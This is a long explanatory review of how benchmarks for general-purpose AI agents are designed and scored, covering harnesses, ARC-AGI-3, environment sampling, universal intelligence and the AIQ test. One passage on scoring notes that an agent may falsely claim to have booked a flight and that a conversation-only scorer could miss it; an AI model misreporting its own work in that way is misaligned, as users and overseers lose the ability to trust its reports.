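# What makes a good benchmark for general-purpose AI agents, and how existing evaluation platforms measure up

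## What is a benchmark for general agents meant to show?

A benchmark for general-purpose AI agents is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, that researchers use to try to estimate how well an agent would do in settings where it has not been tested. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting over many steps and observing the result of each one. Early examples learned to play video games by trial and error. Many of today's agents are built around a large language model and work through web browsers, command lines or company databases. Some developers describe their agents as general, meaning that the same agent should cope with an unfamiliar setting without being rebuilt. No finite test can cover every such setting, so a claim of generality is always an inference, and how far to trust it depends on the benchmark's design.

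### Observation, action and reward

An agent that helps railway passengers might hear from a traveller after a storm has closed a line. She writes that her 14:10 train is not running and that she has to reach the coast by seven without paying more. The agent queries the timetable and finds four connections, but two arrive too late and one has no free seats. It offers her the fourth, waits for her reply, cancels the old ticket and reserves the new seat.

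Everything that reaches the agent is an observation, including her message, the timetable results, and an error if the booking system times out. Everything the agent does to the world outside itself is an action. At the end, a program checks the booking records and returns the reward, which is 1 if she holds a valid seat that meets her conditions and 0 if she does not. The whole run, from her first message to the final check, is one episode.

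The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, and the formal version is short. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, write the interaction as a growing history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… of observations, rewards and actions. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent's performance in that environment is the total reward one should expect:

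V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

In the railway case, every reward is zero until the final check, so V is the probability that the rebooking succeeds. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so in principle the same measure can apply to both a network that plays games and a language model with tools.

### Tasks, environments, benchmarks and platforms

The environment is the whole simulated railway, with its timetable, seats and fare rules, a passenger who answers questions, and the list of calls the agent may make. A task is a goal set within the environment, with a way of scoring the result. Getting this traveller to the coast by seven is one task, and the same railway could support hundreds of others. A benchmark might use a fixed set of 200 tasks, allow 50 actions and three attempts at each, and report the share of attempts that succeed. A platform is the software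 that hosts many environments, such as the railway, a hospital's appointment desk and a spreadsheet, behind a common interface. Researchers can build several benchmarks on one platform.

Sources use "task" differently, which can mislead readers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses "task" in the narrow sense above, calls each attempt a trial and calls the scorer a grader. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses "task" for a whole family of problems, such as finding a way through a maze, and "instance" for one maze with its own width, height and walls. So "a hundred tasks" can mean a hundred kinds of problem or a hundred instances of one kind, depending on the paper.

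### Model, harness and agent

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. To do something like reserve a seat, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the control loop. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this as Agent = H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. They place the environment and the success criteria outside both.

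In one turn of the loop, the harness first converts the booking system's raw reply into something the model can read. It then selects which instructions, earlier messages and tool descriptions to show the model, since the whole history may not fit. The model proposes an action, such as requesting a window seat on the 15:25. The harness checks the proposal against the agent's permissions, sends it to the booking system if it passes, stores the result and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. A single call to the model may lead to several actions or none.

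Anthropic accordingly notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating harness and model together, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends reading every benchmark score as the outcome of a pairing. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs the tests. Here "harness" always means the software around the model.)

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the pairing of model and harness matters by running four models in each of four harnesses. On 45 software-repair tasks, with four runs of each, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in the Codex CLI harness, but MiniMax won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is small for 45 tasks and could be luck. The doubling of MiniMax's score is much harder to attribute to chance, and only the harness had changed. Each harness kept its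 own prompts and its own way of managing memory, so the comparison cannot show which part of the harness was responsible. Still, how well MiniMax M3 repairs software clearly depends on the harness.

### General agents and domain agents

The railway agent might be good at its job because its developers wrote the fare rules into its prompt, added a special parser for timetables and fixed the order of the steps. It would then be a domain agent, one built for a single kind of work, and none of that preparation would help it use a hospital's appointment system. A general agent would have to learn the hospital's system while using it, from whatever descriptions and feedback the system provides. *Ready For General Agents?*, a blog post on how to evaluate such agents, treats this ability to adapt with minimal re-engineering as the property worth measuring.

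The post also argues that a general agent need not perform much worse than a specialised one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the specialised SWE-Agent scores 67% with 4,161 lines of code. Mini SWE-Agent, with 131 lines and the same underlying model, scores 65% at about a seventh of the cost. These results show that a simple agent is enough for repairing software, but not whether either agent could manage the hospital's appointments.

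Situations can also be unfamiliar to different degrees. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) separates success on new tasks in the same environment from success on the same task in a structurally different environment. For a railway agent that has only handled cancellations, a group booking is a new task. If the agent has to rebook a passenger on another railway, with different software and rules, the environment is new. Claims about general agents are mostly about new environments, which makes them harder to support.

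### Two generations of platforms

Evaluation platforms fall roughly into two generations. The older ones host games and simulated worlds for reinforcement learning. The environment supplies the reward, and agents usually train in the same environment they are tested in. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, objected that existing benchmarks typically tested one narrow task per environment, so measuring a broad range of abilities required training agents in many environments. Hafner's Crafter is a survival game that scores a range of achievements, such as finding resources and making tools, inside a single world.

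The newer generation of benchmarks tests agents built on language models. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) credits AgentBench with starting this generation. AgentBench has eight environments, including operating systems, databases and games. The same generation includes GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs several existing benchmarks through one evaluation system. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a recent addition, builds working environments from a taxonomy of application scenarios. Most agents tested on these suites have already been trained. Environments such as a booking database have no built-in score, so someone has to write a scorer for them.

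### From a sample to a general claim

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. A university uses test results to predict how a candidate will do later. Likewise, people who decide that an AI system is fit for its purpose are predicting how it will behave in cases they have not seen.

Legg and Hutter's notation makes the prediction explicit. Let p(μ) be the environment distribution, the rule for how much each environment counts in the total. The quantity of interest is the agent's average performance over all of them:

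G(π) = Σ p(μ) · V(π, μ)

A benchmark gives only an average over the n environments that people happened to build, with each V estimated from a limited number of episodes. The central inference is from that average to G.

The evidence for this step is easy to overrate. Suppose the railway agent succeeds at 90 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so this is a fairly precise estimate of the agent's success rate on this railway. But the tasks sample only one environment, so they provide no information about how much success varies between environments. Running another 900 tasks on the same railway would cut the standard error to about 1 point but still provide no information about that variation.

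Legg and Hutter point out that examiners can assume a person who does well on an intelligence test is not just a collection of algorithms written for the usual question types. A computer program may be exactly that, and could earn a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. To show that a high score on its public games need not reflect general ability, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also had researchers build harnesses while looking at only three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another game. Anyone who saw only the first result would have badly misjudged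 the harness's effect on the second game. This is why benchmark makers value held-out environments, which they keep from the agent and its developers until the test.

### Where the inference breaks

Besides holding environments back, a benchmark needs to sample ones that resemble the real world. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto a US government database of occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. A high average across these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can run a law office, even though it is good evidence that the agent can program.

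A benchmark can also have many tasks but few distinct problems. If 200 railway tasks differ only in the names of the stations, an agent with one working routine passes them all, so the benchmark's real size is closer to one task than to 200. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation regards two games as probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

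Raw results are also hard to combine into one score. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, level 1 takes fewer than 5 actions and level 6 takes about 50. An agent that takes 10% more actions than necessary on level 6 uses 5 extra actions, more than level 1 requires in total, so a plain sum of actions would barely reflect how the agent handled level 1. The problem is worse across environments, because points in a game and a passed check in a booking system have no common unit.

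A score carries little information about how agents compare when the benchmark is too hard or too easy. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four frontier models on its official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too narrow a spread to rank them reliably. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. Under those conditions, the benchmark could no longer identify a better agent, a state researchers call saturation. As Burden observes, two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability if the test discriminates poorly among high performers.

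In ARC Prize's standard harness the same model scored 62.7%, so the interface made a difference of about 37 points. In a simple case of this problem, a railway test that accepts only mouse clicks shuts out an agent that works by typed calls, however well it plans journeys. The ARC-AGI-3 case is subtler. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when its reasoning was kept and old history was summarised instead of deleted. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its finding. An agent that wrote its plans into its visible notes would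 presumably have lost less under the original settings.

Finally, the scorer may be wrong about what happened. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic points out that success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A scorer that reads only the conversation could miss a false claim. *T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service benchmark, scored agents in two ways. A language model acting as judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 4.81 out of 5 for helpfulness, but GPT-5.4 passed an automatic check of its tool calls and their results at least once in three attempts on only about 37% of the tasks. One missing call or detail fails that check, so the gap alone does not show which scorer is more accurate. Strict scorers can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's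 policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, which the scorer counted as a failure.

How much such faults matter depends on what someone wants to claim from the scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. After they repaired the tasks, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). The faulty version was therefore good enough for someone who only wanted to know which agent was best, but it understated the share of the tasks an agent could do by as much as 12 points.

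## Which properties have been proposed, and where do the lists disagree?

Researchers were listing requirements for a good test of general ability long before language-model agents existed. The lists differ mostly because the researchers were trying to solve different problems. Legg and Hutter wrote their list in 2007 to compare existing tests of machine intelligence, from the Turing test to their own mathematical definition, so its twelve properties are very broad. For instance, a test should measure ability from very low levels to superintelligence, favour no species or culture, need no human judges, and run quickly and automatically.

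Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted a roadmap that separate research groups could share. They adapted eight characteristics from earlier work by Laird and Wray, hoping to exclude narrow systems at the outset. Among these, the environment should be complex, dynamic and open, other agents should affect the outcome, and tasks should be novel. The agent's existence should also be "long-term and continual", which rules out agents that start every episode afresh.

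### Environments that researchers can tune

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, had a more practical complaint. Most evaluations gave a single score that nobody could compare with performance on other tasks, and most environments were too rigid to show why a system had failed. They described a framework for building benchmarks, which should have three abilities:

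- People can easily construct environments, combine them or take them apart, and scale them with predictable effects.
- The framework can generate environments procedurally from a specification, and make them grow as the learner progresses.
- Researchers can analyse features such as complexity, similarity and observability.

They added eleven properties, most of which are settings the designer can vary. An environment may be deterministic or partly random. It may wait for the agent or change on its own (dynamism), and actions and observations may happen at any moment and at different speeds (asynchronicity). Space and time may be continuous to a chosen degree. Events may recur in cycles that an agent could learn, and several chains of cause and effect may run in parallel. The designer also sets how much of the world the agent can observe, how much it can control, whether it can undo its mistakes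 (ergodicity) and how many other agents there are. Repeatability is a fixed requirement. Even an environment with random events must be able to run again exactly as before, so that researchers can trace what happened.

In their worked example, which is a few lines of code, an agent has to get from (4, 10) to a goal at (3, 3), and at each step it can change each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while every other step gives −1. The second coordinate has to change by 7, and the first can change by 1 during the same moves, so the agent needs at least seven steps. An episode of n steps that reaches the goal has a total reward of 11 − n, so the best possible total is 4.

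To make the space continuous, the designer replaces the two controls with an angle θ and moves the agent by

dx = dt · cos θ,  dy = dt · sin θ

where dt is the length of a time step. The agent now has to come within a distance of 1. If the designer sets the goal's x-coordinate to 4 + 3 sin(t), the goal swings back and forth between 1 and 7. A further edit delays the agent's view of its own position by one step and shows the goal only at every other step. The agent then has to predict where the goal will be, although the task is still to reach it.

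Predictable effects are harder to guarantee than this suggests. In the continuous version with a fixed goal, the shortest route with dt = 1 again takes seven steps and returns 4. With dt = 0.1, the same route takes 61 steps and the best total falls to −50, because the penalty applies at every step. Someone comparing raw scores would conclude that the task had become far harder. Thórisson and colleagues warned that small changes in code can have large effects. They had built tasks about as complex as Pac-Man and Pong but reported no tests of learning systems, so they had not yet shown that tuning has diagnostic value.

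### Many environments and no criteria for choosing them

By 2017, many environments were available. OpenAI's Universe platform alone offered 1,000, and Microsoft and DeepMind had released customisable 3D worlds. Hernández-Orallo, Baroni, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2017), in the AI Magazine report *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, called the result "an unstructured collection of tasks". They found no clear criteria for including, excluding or weighting tasks.

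The mix of tasks on a platform can determine which agent wins. Suppose agent A succeeds at 80% of arcade games and 20% of language tasks, while agent B succeeds at 50% of both. On a platform with 50 arcade games and 5 language tasks, A wins by about 75% to 50%. If contributors add 95 language tasks, B wins by 50% to 40%, though neither agent has changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that performance on "all tasks" is meaningless without a probability distribution over them. They noted rival proposals for this distribution, based on how short a task's description is, how difficult the task is, or which tasks humans and other animals face every day.

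They compared the situation to the early years of psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Researchers could organise the tasks using a theory of how tasks resemble one another or a statistical analysis of many AI systems' results. Speakers at a workshop they reported on agreed that tests need tasks that were not in the systems' training, but disagreed about whether to derive those tasks from first principles or from the lives of humans and other intelligent beings.

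### Skill that developers can buy

A well-chosen collection can still reward the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of it or by training on unlimited data. He therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, which in outline is an average over tasks of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

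Priors are the part of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what training prepared the system for. Suppose two agents reach the same skill at the same task, and each starts with a fifth of the information needed. One needs another fifth from experience, while the other needs three-fifths. All else equal, the first scores twice as high (1/0.4 against 1/0.8).

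Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet turned the idea into guidelines:

- Benchmark makers should show empirically that scores predict success on real-world tasks.
- Different researchers who test the same system should reach the same conclusions.
- Neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks in advance.
- The makers should state how much generalisation the test demands and which priors it assumes.
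- Nobody should be able to raise a score by practising on unlimited data.
- The test should be fair to humans and machines, and require only a human-sized amount of practice.

Chollet's guideline on practice conflicts with the framework that Thórisson and colleagues wanted. They valued automatic generation because it provides a virtually unlimited supply of new environments. Chollet objects that developers can train on that same supply, and that a developer who works out the generating program may be able to solve everything it produces. He therefore had most of the tasks in his own benchmark, ARC, written by hand.

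The ARC Prize Foundation believes the newest models had trained on so many tasks like those in its earlier tests that they no longer needed to adapt much when taking them (*ARC-AGI-3*). A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different in kind from the public ones.

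### One agent across many benchmarks

The blog post *Ready For General Agents?* starts from a more mundane obstacle: it is hard to run the same agent on two benchmarks at all. Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service, expects an agent to send messages to a user, while WebArena expects it to click on web pages. Even success has three names, a "resolved" flag in SWE-bench, a "success" field in AppWorld and a reward of 1 in Tau-Bench. The post ends with an eight-point checklist, which in plain words runs as follows:

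1. The agent's interface works in any environment, with standard forms for tasks, actions and observations.
2. The environment accepts any design of agent, whatever its memory, tools or communication protocol.
3. The environment supplies actions, observations and documentation, but no hints about strategy and no help that makes up for an agent's weaknesses.
4. Agents have a way to discover how the environment works, and the test measures how efficiently they do it.
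5. All environments report results in the same way, including cost and robustness, with full logs.
6. Researchers can compare models, agents, environments and protocols, and separate their effects.
7. Tests are affordable, can run in parallel, and track the computing they use.
8. New environments and future protocols fit in without a redesign.

The post also advises against settling on one existing protocol now, since researchers may want to evaluate the protocol itself. The checklist doesn't cover which environments to include or how to weight them, so a platform could satisfy all eight points and still have the problem that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues identified.

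### Learning or finished skill

Chollet argues that a test of final skill alone fails to measure what matters. ARC-AGI-3 applies this view by counting the actions an agent takes in an unfamiliar game, including those used to work out the rules. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), an exploration benchmark, goes further. The desirable traits it lists include rules that change without notice and a performance curve over the whole interaction instead of a single final result.

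*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures whether the final state or submission is correct, across 24 kinds of task such as rebooking a disrupted train journey and matching invoices to orders. It also tests one form of adaptation by giving agents outdated information and correcting it partway through. Of 360 pairings of a model with a task, 52 went from success to failure and 20 went from failure to success. Each pairing had only one run per condition, so some of these changes are surely chance, but the imbalance suggests that corrections cause failures that a score for existing skill alone would miss.

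The right choice depends on the purpose. A railway company that plans to use one agent for years can reasonably care most about its success rate after it has learned the work. But a claim that the agent will cope with unfamiliar software is about its ability to learn. Testing finished skill in a held-out environment gives partial evidence for that claim, since the agent has to learn something during the episode to succeed, but such a test cannot distinguish a fast learner from an agent that already knew a similar system.

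### Abstract or familiar tasks

ARC's puzzles contain no language and no real-world objects, because Chollet wanted to exclude knowledge that some test-takers have and others lack. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that scores on such puzzles are a poor guide to usefulness. They compared models' ARC scores with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that models with higher ARC scores were not necessarily rated higher. Nor did higher ARC scores reliably mean better performance on practical tasks such as question answering. The LMArena result is weak evidence on its own, because the ratings measure preference and ARC is meant to test reasoning. The objection is still a serious one, because Chollet's own guidelines require proof that a benchmark's scores predict real-world success, and he acknowledged that ARC had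 none.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, take a position in between. They propose to sample from all the games that people might design for one another and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. They argue that a purely mathematical distribution would put most of its weight on games that nobody would build or want to play. Their proposal depends on the view that games distil the skills people need in life. Their first 100 games include only casual digital games.

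In 2007, Legg and Hutter wanted a test that was not centred on humans. Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The two approaches are compatible if their goals differ. The newer framework is meant to show how far AI is from matching human abilities, which requires human scores.

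### One score or a profile

Legg and Hutter wrote that the result of a test should be "a scalar value, or perhaps a vector", and researchers still disagree about which. ARC-AGI-3 produces one number. Burnell and colleagues want a profile that compares a system with the range of human performance on each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They argue that a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle in some real situations. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives both a total score and a profile. GPT-5's total was 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, but only the profile showed that long-term memory was a critical weakness.

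Dhar and colleagues give a more mathematical reason to distrust averages. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard. One agent passes every easy task and no hard one, while another passes half of each. Both score 50%. In a workplace where 80% of the tasks are easy, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second still only 50%. Dhar and colleagues propose treating success as a function of difficulty, ψ(h), and measuring generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of that curve. This number is also misleading on its own, so it needs to be paired with a measure of capability. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond, their formula gives S² = H³/12, so an agent that stops at difficulty 1 scores as eight times as "general" as one that reaches difficulty 4.

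Profiles need more data than averages do. Zhu and colleagues report results for eight groups of tasks, but each group has only three tasks, each run once in the basic condition, so a model can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100% in a group. A difference of one task is weak evidence that a model is better at finance than at travel. A profile with enough tasks in the relevant category is clearly more useful than a single score for choosing an agent to do a particular job. A single score is adequate for tracking progress, provided its makers publish the weights used to calculate it.

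### Criteria for judging a benchmark

These disputes are partly about what a benchmark is for, and its makers can reasonably take either side if they say which. The criteria below apply in either case.

| Criterion | One-line test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Do the makers say which environments they could have chosen, and how much each one counts? | Hernández-Orallo and colleagues; Ying and colleagues |
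| Held-out environments | Are the test environments new to both the agent and its developers? | Chollet; Burnell and colleagues |
| Diversity | Does a high score require many different solutions, or would one routine do? | Adams and colleagues; *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Common scale | Does the same normalised score mean roughly the same thing in every environment? | Chollet; *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Adaptive difficulty | Can the test become harder or easier in response to the agent's results? | Thórisson and colleagues |
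| Neutral interface | Can agents of different designs take the test without a rebuild or an unfair handicap? | *Ready For General Agents?* |
| Valid scoring | Does the scorer pass an episode if, and only if, the agent has achieved the goal? | Zhu and colleagues |
| Repeatability | Would another team that tested the same agent reach the same conclusion? | Thórisson and colleagues; Chollet |

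## How should environments be sampled?

Adding easy trials to a benchmark can raise an agent's score without improving the agent. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 navigation trials. If it also passes 1,000 added trials in which the reward lies directly in front of it, its success rate rises from 50% to about 95% (1,050 out of 1,100).

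Both percentages are correct averages, but for different mixes of trials. The original trials made up all of the first test but only 9% of the larger one. If the designers had decided beforehand that original and trivial trials should each count for half, the score would be 75% whether they ran ten trivial trials or 1,000. Designers therefore have to decide separately how much each kind of environment counts and how many trials to run in each. The weights determine what the score measures, and the number of trials affects only its precision.

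### Every environment a computer can simulate

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid having to pick environments by including all of them. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

This sum has the same form as the average G, with each environment μ weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). V(π, μ) is again the expected total reward. The sum includes every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

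K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity because there are far too few short programs to produce them all.

Equal weights are impossible here, since there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, and they want a test that rewards it on average. Each additional bit in the program that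 describes an environment halves the environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

They also worked out how some simple agents would compare. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher, and an agent that also plans one step ahead would do better than both. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one on the next step. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward will choose to rest.

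Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. Establishing K requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever. Legg and Hutter therefore call Υ a definition and not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. That definition is useful even though real tests of randomness can check only some patterns.

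### Trivial, complex and useless environments

A sample drawn with these weights might contain few environments worth testing agents on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that solved every environment below 20 bits and none above would outscore one that did reasonably well everywhere, but they doubt that the first agent would be more intelligent.

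The 95% figure depends on how the reference machine encodes programs. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, shows that although an environment's weight halves with each additional bit in its program, the number of environments can grow almost as fast. If programs consist of 4-bit characters, with one character reserved to mark the end, the total weight at each length falls by only about 6% per additional character. With 12-bit characters, it falls by about 0.02%. The weight therefore need not be concentrated on 16 environments. But Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, notes that on any machine a finite number of environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

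An environment with a long description can also be easy, although a hard environment must have a long description. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps indefinitely. Its description is long because it has to list all 1,000 steps, but an agent with a good memory can master it. In another of their examples, a single sequence of n actions leads to a complicated region, and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. With two possible actions and n = 10, an agent that acts at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of never seeing the complicated region.

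Legg and Hutter knew that a complex environment can be easy. Their example is an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still weighted environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of an environment, not to the strategies that succeed in it. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that adding more complex environments to a sample does not guarantee a harder test.

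Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's other objection is that in many environments, the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Some environments always give the same reward and others give rewards at random, so neither kind can separate a good agent from a bad one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive over n actions, meaning that after any sequence of actions, the agent can still choose between two action sequences of the same length, at most n, that lead to different total rewards.

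The railway test described earlier fails this requirement because once the last seat to the coast has gone, every further action leads to a reward of 0. Draughts fails too, since a player can reach a position that is lost whatever happens next. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest repairing such games by scoring a loss after 45 moves as better than a loss after 25. They do allow irreversible mistakes, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, provided that the agent's later choices still affect its reward.

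This is a sensible way to remove environments that no agent can influence, but it also removes some useful ones. The railway test separates agents that book the last seat in time from those that don't, even though nothing an agent does matters once the seat is gone. A designer who wants to test whether agents avoid irreversible failures should keep such environments and perhaps end the episode when the failure occurs.

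For their own test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe draw a finite sample of reward-sensitive environments and limit the number of steps in each. They replace K with a measure that adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. The step limit makes this measure computable, and environments that take hours to respond become rare.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

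Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test that stays closer to the original definition. They call it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, and it works as follows:

1. A computer generates a random program in BF, a tiny programming language. Its eight symbols move along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write or form loops. Every additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs come up more often and nobody has to calculate K.
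2. The test discards programs that need more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. Some of these would never halt and others are merely slow, but no procedure can always tell which. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The test also discards programs that lack an instruction to read or an instruction to write, since these cannot interact with an agent.
3. The agent's action goes onto the program's input tape, along with a history of earlier actions. The program runs, and its first output symbol becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100. The next symbol becomes the observation. This repeats until the episode ends.
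4. The test runs each program again with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
5. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs.

Most random programs reveal little about an agent, so Legg and Veness used stratified sampling. They grouped the programs by features such as length and ran more episodes in groups with more variable results and higher probability. In the final average, they still weighted each group by its original probability.

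Suppose short programs have 40% of the probability and results with a standard deviation of 5 points, while long programs have 60% and a standard deviation of 20. The best allocation is proportional to 0.4 × 5 and 0.6 × 20, or 2 to 12, so out of 7,000 episodes, 1,000 should use short programs and 6,000 long ones. If the agent averages 30 points on short programs and 10 on long ones, its score is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18. Taking a plain average over the 7,000 episodes would give about 13, and would be the same mistake as adding 1,000 trivial trials to a navigation test. In the real test, stratified sampling cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% for one agent, without changing what the score measured. Legg and Veness estimate that stratified sampling made the test roughly four times as efficient.

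They ran 10,000 samples per test for every agent except the slowest, MC-AIXI. With episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents came out in the order the researchers had expected, from worst to best:

- Random, which chooses actions at random
- Freq, which learns the average reward for each action but ignores observations
- Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that takes observations into account
- Q(λ), a more general version of the same algorithm
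- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
- MC-AIXI, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan

MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter episodes, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The other agents ranked in the same order as before. Allowing MC-AIXI more planning before each action consistently raised its score.

These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence that AIQ measures general ability, since any reasonable test should place a planning agent above a random one. Legg and Veness also tried many settings for the learning agents and reported the ones that scored best. The scores therefore show the agents' performance after tuning on BF programs, and could be lower in a collection of environments the developers had never seen.

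### Who chooses the reference machine?

An environment's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Environments with a list structure carry more weight on a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language designed around lists, because their programs are short there, just as environments with logical rules carry more weight on a machine designed for such rules.

The choice of machine matters little for complexity itself. One machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. But the weights are powers of two, so a constant of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024. No ranking would change if this affected every environment equally, but it can affect some environments and not others.

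Hibbard gives an extreme example of this problem. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" simulates that environment. Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never finish. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs whatever follows them as an ordinary program. Chess then has a weight of ½, and every ordinary program is n + 1 bits longer, so with n = 10 all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048. The machine can still simulate everything, but an excellent chess program gets almost the highest possible score.

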